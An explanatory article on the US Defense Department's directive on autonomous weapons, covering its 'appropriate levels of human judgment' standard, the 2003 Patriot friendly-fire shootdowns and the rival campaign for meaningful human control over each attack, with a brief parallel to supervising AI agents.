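# "Appropriate levels of human judgment": how the US directive on autonomous weapons places human control, and what it teaches about supervising AI agents

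## Where people can control a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

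Much of the argument over that phrase is about when people should exercise judgment. They can do so when approving one strike, or months earlier, when deciding what a weapon will be able to attack and where. Supporters of the rival standard, meaningful human control, mostly want informed human control over each attack, while American policy gives more weight to the earlier decisions. Companies that run many AI agents under a few supervisors now face a similar choice between having a supervisor approve each action and having the supervisor set limits beforehand and let the agent work.

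### The chain of decisions

The first people to control such a weapon are its designers, who decide what its sensors can detect, which targets its software will recognise and what it does when it finds none. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, is a simple example. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes it in his 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The drone circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches an onboard library of enemy radars, homes in on the source and attacks. Nobody approves the strike itself, but people choose which radars are in the library, which region the drone searches and when it is launched.

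The directive limits what American designers may build. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive's 2012 version. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the directive, Scharre (2023) concludes that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography. A system's operating limits are the area, time, target types and conditions within which the department has approved it to act. Designers must also build an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It must show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

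To test the design, the directive calls for realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and for analysis of behaviour that nobody anticipated. This testing is meant to help avoid unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive's glossary sets the aim as keeping this risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than eliminating it, and adds that a weapon which never engages anything is not the goal. After fielding, the armed service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests, since a good result in one environment is weak evidence about another.

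Before the department buys or modifies a weapon, lawyers check whether it is consistent with domestic and international law. They review the weapon and its intended use, so they cannot determine whether a particular strike two years later will be lawful. The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must keep that training up to date so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom forces may use force, further limit the weapon's use.

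The next point of control is the decision to deploy. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Someone then activates the weapon. A weapon like the Harpy requires no human action after that. With other weapons, an operator can supervise the weapon and stop an attack that is going wrong, or the weapon can wait for a person to approve a specific target.

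People exercise system-level control through design, testing, legal review, training and the decision to deploy. Under per-action approval, a person approves each strike before it happens. People who set limits for a whole system have test data, legal advice and time, but they have to decide without seeing the particular target. A person who approves a strike can look at that target, though perhaps only for seconds and only through the system's own sensors. Supervision doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the supervisor approves nothing in advance and has to notice a mistake in time to intervene.

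System-level control can satisfy the American standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that human judgment over the use of force requires broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon, but not manual control of it. How much involvement is enough remains open, since the directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it.

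### What the law of war asks of the people in the chain

The law of war places three duties on those who plan and order attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, which they must tell apart from civilians and civilian objects. (Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.) Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest statement of these duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts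 all three duties as binding on its forces. Proportionality is probably the hardest duty to meet in advance, because it depends on who is near the target and how much the target matters that day. A commander who launches something like a Harpy has to make that estimate before launch for every radar it might find.

### Three categories of weapon

The department classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Other capabilities do not affect the classification, so a missile that can adjust its own flight path is no more autonomous under the directive than one that cannot. CSIS points out that the definitions do not mention machine learning. The Harpy, which uses ordinary software, therefore qualifies as autonomous.

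Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but the weapon goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may detect, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target after launch. The operator's choice does not guarantee what these missiles hit, so crews follow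 tactics that maximise the probability that the selected targets are the only ones in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type of target, such as tanks of a given model, does not qualify. A weapon that an operator sends after any tank of that model therefore selects its own targets and is autonomous.

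This distinction is harder to apply in the field. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the area where the brigade sent them to search. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the drones now have to determine which tanks belonged to it. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable.

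### One drone, three possible categories

The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, shows that technical features alone don't determine a weapon's category. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets autonomously and coordinate attacks as a swarm when connected to Anduril's Lattice software. The Altius would be an autonomous weapon if its users let it choose and attack targets without anyone able to intervene. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who watches and can intervene, which would make it operator-supervised. In practice, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage each potential target. If so, its users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

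The aircraft could be the same in all three cases, with settings and orders making the difference. That is reassuring in one way, since an army can own a very capable machine and still keep the choice of targets in human hands. It also means that the restraint may be easier to remove than a physical limit would be. The directive has some protection against this. Commanders may not move a weapon into a use that needs special approval without obtaining that approval. Nor does the existence of a more restrained setting exempt a weapon from scrutiny: Scharre notes that the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system both have modes with different levels of autonomy, and reads the 2023 text as requiring a review wherever a weapon has an autonomous mode. (The directive does exempt some defensive uses.)

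### In the loop and on the loop

Outside the directive, people usually describe human control by a person's place in a decision loop. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person has selected or approved the target, and "on the loop" if the weapon can proceed alone while the person watches and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human involvement after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches the three phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

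"In the loop" only roughly describes the semi-autonomous category. The phrase suggests to most people that a person approves each strike, but the category doesn't require that. An operator who selects a formation of twelve tanks makes one decision that may cover twelve strikes. An operator who fires a homing missile may have no part in what happens after launch.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although senior officers have said in public that it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that existing policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a person must authorise lethal attacks on people, and he thought this requirement was well within current policy. In the CSIS commentary, Allen writes that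 Pelini "is simply wrong". The mistake was odd, because the directive permitted the kind of autonomy Pelini was working on and even exempted it from special review. Allen was writing about the 2012 text, but the 2023 text has no such rule either and does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

Mistakenly believing that the policy contains a ban may lead officers to leave out automation that it allows. It may also lead outsiders to assume that a person approves every strike, when the directive requires only that people exercise judgment at some stage.

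### What a directive can bind

Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the department's rules for its own policy documents, a directive is an internal order that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary normally signs it. To direct the public or another government agency, the department has to publish in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, but not the police, the border authorities or the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch notes, has played an active role in using armed drones. It affects manufacturers only through what the department is willing to buy. But in an armed conflict, the law of war binds the United States whichever agency fires.

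The Department of War can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside the usual process, and the department does not post those memorandums on its public website. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, an approval by three top officials that many autonomous weapons need. The general requirement of human judgment still applies after a waiver, but those officials no longer check whether the weapon meets it.

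Presidents can order changes too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 text. Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The statutes that the Congressional Research Service listed in March 2026 require the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, to report any waiver, and to report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of them makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement.

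## The first directive and the accidents behind it, 2003 to 2022

When the Department of Defense wrote its standard in 2012, it already owned weapons that could fire without an operator's approval, and no government had yet published a detailed policy on such weapons. That summer the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary independent advice, urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the directive came out. The department had also seen what could go wrong in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

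### The Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the air, a computer that classifies them and launchers that fire interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

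When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. At Dhahran, one battery failed to fire because a software problem kept it from tracking a Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a congressional audit quoted by The Register (2004). The Army nevertheless left the war very confident in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that this confidence would lead to trouble, but he did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

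### One minute to identify a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

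The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command, which investigated separately, found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on a failure in the aircraft's transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, but it also found several problems on the ground. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft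 used. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to the British account, people did decide to fire. But almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

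After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, its seeker switched on and locked on to a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot,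 whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The case suggests that adding a human step is not enough to make a weapon safe. Commanders had added one for that purpose, but the person who took it did not realise that it was the decision to fire.

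The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get that approval, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

### What the investigators blamed

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) studied the Patriot's performance for ten months and published an unclassified summary. It judged the system a substantial success against missiles, since crews had engaged all nine that threatened defended areas and none did any damage. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

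The task force identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The air defence systems did not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, the Patriot used a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software. This made sense against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

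Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so the two mistakes were 18% of the total, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. When real targets are rare and friendly aircraft are common, mistakes can make up a large share of the shots even if the error rate per aircraft is very low.

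The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions. An unclassified extract from its full report called for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", with training on confusing scenarios that contain surprises.

In his own inquiry, Hawley was less hopeful about what oversight could do. The general who requested it had asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He also found that much had gone wrong before the crews had to react. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified some tracks, but its developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army routinely put inexperienced people in key positions, and its training rewarded rote drills. According to an Army briefing reported in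 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

Ding (2024) compares four cases of software in military operations and traces the Patriot's malfunction further back, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction. Hawley and Ding disagree about culture, but both find important causes in decisions that people made years before anyone fired, which are the decisions system-level control is supposed to get right.

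Hawley also warns that a general standard can have little effect in practice. When he wrote in 2017, air defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, the requirement made little difference to how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials would say that a system met it even if that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

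### The text of November 2012

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Its central sentence already required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary did not define the phrase, and the 2023 glossary does not either.

The directive's other stated aim was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Such failures included coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

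Three kinds of weapon could go through the department's ordinary procurement procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not
- supervised autonomous weapons that defended a crewed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that they did not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

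Every other weapon needed a senior review, in which the Under Secretary for policy, the Under Secretary for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, they had to ensure that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would finish its engagements in the time its commander intended or else stop and request human input, and that it had safeguards against failure and tampering. They also needed a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second, they looked for proof from testing and training, along with a final legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the three could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive every requirement except the legal reviews.

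Scharre told Breaking Defense in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) that the drafters intended the policy to authorise autonomy for defensive purposes, as in the Navy's Aegis system, and leave anything else for senior leaders to decide. "It's not a red light," he said, comparing the policy to a stop sign, where a driver halts, checks the situation and can then go on.

Scharre also explains in his annotated edition of the directive that exempting only defences for places with people in them kept people close enough to a supervised weapon to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The drafters also worried about lost contact, so they required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles to be designed not to start choosing their own targets if communications failed.

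In his notes, Scharre calls "appropriate levels of human judgment" a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, but he does not explain why the drafters chose the word "appropriate" or left it undefined. One plausible reason is that the same sentence had to cover a ship under attack from dozens of missiles and a drone hunting for tanks, and no single amount of human involvement would suit both.

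### How far the accidents shaped it

In his preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, Scharre calls the lessons of the Patriot "vital" for understanding the roles of people and automation in lethal systems. But he doesn't say there or in his annotated edition that the shootdowns prompted the directive. This connection is an inference from the directive's text, which only partly supports it.

Some provisions seem to respond to the 2003 accidents. The directive required that operators get traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which might have saved the F/A-18. It also required testing in realistic conditions and training on the limits of a system's autonomy. But any competent automation specialist could have recommended all of this without having heard of the Patriot.

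Other provisions are harder to explain as responses to the accidents. The Defense Science Board had asked for a person in the loop, but the directive did not require one. It also exempted supervised defence of a crewed site from the senior review, its strictest check, so a Patriot in that role would have skipped that review, though the general rules on testing, training and human judgment still applied. There was a case for the exemption, since people cannot keep up with a large missile attack, and even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation for that purpose. Still, it is hard to believe that the drafters designed the senior review mainly to prevent another Patriot accident. They seem to have had newer and less familiar weapons in mind.

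### A ban to some readers and a licence to others

People began to disagree about the directive within days. Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on international politics, criticised a misleading headline in the trade press and pointed out that the text did not require every autonomous weapon to have a human override. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Gubrud, who supported a ban, went further in *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead* (2013), complaining that people had mistaken the policy for a cautious one.

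Campaigners were among those people. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the directive as a prohibition on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons, limited in time and open to waiver. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* reported the group's view that the directive was in effect the world's first moratorium. The time limit came from a clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the Department of Defense reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. But that clause applied to the whole document, including the reviews, and followed the department's general rules for directives. When the department amended the text in May 2017, it removed the clause and described the changes as administrative updates to titles and references.

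Both readings are understandable given how the drafters arranged the text. The directive listed three exempt uses, and the next paragraph let three officials approve the rest. That approval was the normal route for other uses, and the waiver was a separate way around it. But the only lethal role for an autonomous weapon among the exempt uses was supervised defence, so a reader who stopped there might well conclude that the department had banned all others. Gubrud's reading was therefore closer to the text than Human Rights Watch's, though "full speed ahead" does not fit a process that required two rounds of approval from some of the most senior people in the Pentagon.

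The belief in a ban lasted longest inside the military. In early 2019 the Army advertised for help with ATLAS, a project to speed up targeting for armoured vehicles, and the wording led to headlines about killing machines. The Army responded that a person would always make the final decision to fire, in keeping with Pentagon policy. DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019), an article carried by one of the Defense Department's information centres, repeated that the directive guaranteed this. But when Breaking Defense asked a question using the phrase "human in the loop", department spokesperson Elissa Smith advised against attributing such a requirement to the department, because the phrase was not in the directive.

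Colonel Pelini made his mistaken statement two years after that. Allen corrected him in a piece for CSIS and added that no other department policy contained such a rule either. He also noted that Breaking Defense, which had reported the point correctly in 2019, told its readers in 2021 that official policy required a human decision. He wanted the department to publish a handbook with a diagram showing which weapons needed review.

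### Why nobody had used the senior review

For its 2019 article, Breaking Defense also asked whether the waiver meant that secret programmes might already include lethal AI. Smith replied, more than six years after the directive was issued, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Breaking Defense later gave two possible explanations in *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Either no weapon had the combination of features that triggers a review, or the department had waived the review for those that did.

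There is decent evidence for the first. The autonomous weapons that the United States openly operated, such as Aegis and the Phalanx gun, were defensive and largely exempt. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the military was designing new weapons so that people still had to approve lethal force, although minor changes could remove that step. The most advanced autonomous craft were still experiments, and the directive did not apply to laboratory work or field experiments. As Human Rights Watch noted, the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, reasoning that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

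The evidence for waivers is much weaker. Smith was answering a question about waivers, and her reply makes most sense as a denial. Her wording doesn't rule them out, since a weapon with a waiver is, strictly speaking, not required to undergo review. But three very senior officials had to request a waiver jointly and a fourth had to agree, and there is no public sign that anyone asked for one.

A third possibility is that some weapons should have gone to review but nobody sent them. Scharre writes that the 2012 text did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. Nothing in the procurement process made officials consider the question either. The phrase "specific target groups", which helps separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, was undefined and caused considerable confusion. Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University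 of Pennsylvania and later the official responsible for the directive, complained to Defense One (2019) that it was unclear what counted as an autonomous weapon. An office that misclassified its weapon as semi-autonomous would not have known that it needed a review, so it would have had no reason to request a waiver.

Allen viewed the process more favorably. He wrote that, as of 2022, no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through it, and he called this perhaps the strongest proof of its rigor. This is weak proof, because applicants would also stay away if they had no interest in such weapons, did not know how to start the process, or believed the policy banned them. Allen's own article documents that this last belief was widespread.

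If no weapon qualified for review, the services spent the standard's first several years applying "appropriate levels of human judgment" to their own familiar weapons, and the three officials never had to decide what the phrase meant in a hard case. Waivers would be more troubling, because they would mean that hard cases had arisen and the department had chosen not to examine them. If officials simply missed some cases, the wording may have been adequate but the department lacked the means to apply it. Most likely no weapon qualified, though officials probably missed some cases too. Outsiders have had little chance to check since then. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would no longer say whether any weapon had been through the process, though one official said that reviews under the new text had begun.

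## The demand for meaningful human control over each attack, 2013 to 2022

In April 2013, five months after the Pentagon issued its directive, the small British group Article 36 proposed a stricter standard. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Campaigners, academics and diplomats soon adopted the phrase, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted a person to watch the target area and be able to abort the strike. Others would have accepted a weapon that attacked unsupervised if someone understood what it would do and would be accountable for it.

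### A gap in a British pledge

The group takes its name from the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. It was responding to two statements by the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 military doctrine note had described a hypothetical drone that fired based on its own sensor data, without a person's approval, and had stated that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

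Article 36 pointed out that nobody expects a weapon to operate without a person setting some limits on its mission. If that alone counted as human control, the minister's promise would rule out very little. The group therefore asked for three things: adequate information for the people who plan and carry out an attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the outcome.

The idea quickly reached the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, said people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Of 26 countries, only Britain responded that existing law was enough.

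### Five accounts of what control requires

In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, held their first talks on autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, presented the strictest version of the demand there. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) quotes and criticises the committee's "minimum necessary standards".

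Two more papers followed in April 2016. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), defined the weapons campaigners wanted to ban as those that would "select and engage targets without meaningful human control". Under this definition, banning the weapons is the same as requiring meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets.

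The other paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, was a briefing for diplomats by Heather Roff, an academic at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36. They started from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. They treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still had to agree on what kind of control was necessary.

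Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, then tried to supply a theory of meaningful human control. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draws on the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long debated when people control their own actions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, had been urging limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without saying whether they should be legally binding. In May 2021 it asked states for binding rules (ICRC, 2021).

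| Version | What a person must know | What a person must decide | What it must be possible to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | The target area, why any specific object is a proposed target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects | Whether to start each attack | Not listed |
| Robot arms control committee, 2014 | The full situation in the target area, including any change since planning | Whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, with time to deliberate | The attack, rapidly |
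| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | The intended outcome, the technology and the context | Whether to start each attack, while the information is still relevant | The process, though another system may do the stopping |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | What the system can do, its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible | How to design or deploy the system; no decision close to the attack is strictly necessary | Not a general condition |
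| ICRC, 2021 | What would trigger a strike, and enough about the setting to be reasonably certain that the attack will be lawful | Whether to launch a specific attack within set limits, but not each target | The weapon, in time to prevent harm |

The versions differ a good deal on how an attack may be stopped. Because some systems work faster than people can, Roff and Moyes allow a machine to intervene instead of a person, and for them "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A weapon with a reliable automatic cut-off might meet their standard but not the robot arms control committee's.

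Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that look quite unlike the others. One, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to change with the facts and with the moral reasons of the relevant people. If a commander would not attack with children present, the system must detect children when they are there, report none when they are absent, and act accordingly. The philosophers give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was right every time, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A weapon could likewise do very well in tests without tracking what its commander cares about.

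Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand its capabilities and realise that others may hold them responsible for what it does. Even if everyone means well, control can fail if no single person meets both requirements. For example, the programmers may know the weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

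The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies more on outright limits than on a definition of control. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and to places without civilians. But it would still permit some autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons whose user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". So even the ICRC does not always ask for a person to approve each action.

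*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) reviewed proposals for meaningful human control published between 2013 and 2021 and identified five core elements. Its premise was that the phrase had been of limited use to lawmakers because nobody was clear about what it covered. The United States kept to its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment."

### The argument from legal judgment

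Supporters of the demand give three main reasons for it. The legal one runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. The right answer depends on circumstances at the time, which may change between launch and strike.
3. These are partly moral judgments, and the law asks people to make them.
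4. Therefore people must judge each attack, using information that is still current.

The ICRC supports the second premise with good examples. Enemy forces may be using a civilian vehicle when a commander launches a weapon, then abandon it before the weapon strikes. A soldier may surrender or be wounded in too many ways for a fixed target profile to cover. The premise is weaker for a warship or a military radar, which usually remains a lawful target from one hour to the next, although civilians can still move close to it.

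The third, more philosophical premise is that people have to decide what is proportionate, argue about their decisions afterwards and develop the law in the process. The British doctrine note had said that proportionality would be difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected that there is nothing to solve, since no formula fixes how much civilian harm is too much for a given military advantage. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman makes the related point that military rules, unlike the rules in a computer program, always need interpretation.

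Critics ask what the demand adds. Horowitz and Scharre wonder what problem would remain if a future weapon could meet every requirement of the law of war. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* similarly objects that combatants already have to gather the required information about the target and the weapon's effects. Roff and Moyes reasonably answer that legal duties attach to "attacks", but the law does not say exactly where one attack ends and the next begins. If armies come to treat a week of autonomous strikes over a whole region as one attack, they can claim to have obeyed the law after making a single judgment at the start.

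The argument shows that a commander's judgment becomes outdated, so the weapon's area and running time should be small enough for that judgment to remain valid. But it does not show that a person must approve every strike, because a commander who sends a weapon against ships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may already have made all the necessary judgments.

### The argument from responsibility

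The second argument is about what happens when an attack goes wrong:

1. If an attack kills people unlawfully, someone should be answerable for it.
2. Nobody can fairly be held responsible, least of all in a criminal court, without having had enough knowledge and control.
3. A weapon is not a moral agent, so it cannot take the blame.
4. If the weapon chose the target, there may be no person who had the necessary knowledge and control.
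5. Therefore a person must make an informed decision about each attack.

Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of this gap. In both cases, though, a person gave the decisive order without understanding the situation. Requiring a person to approve each strike fills the gap only if that person knows enough to be fairly blamed.

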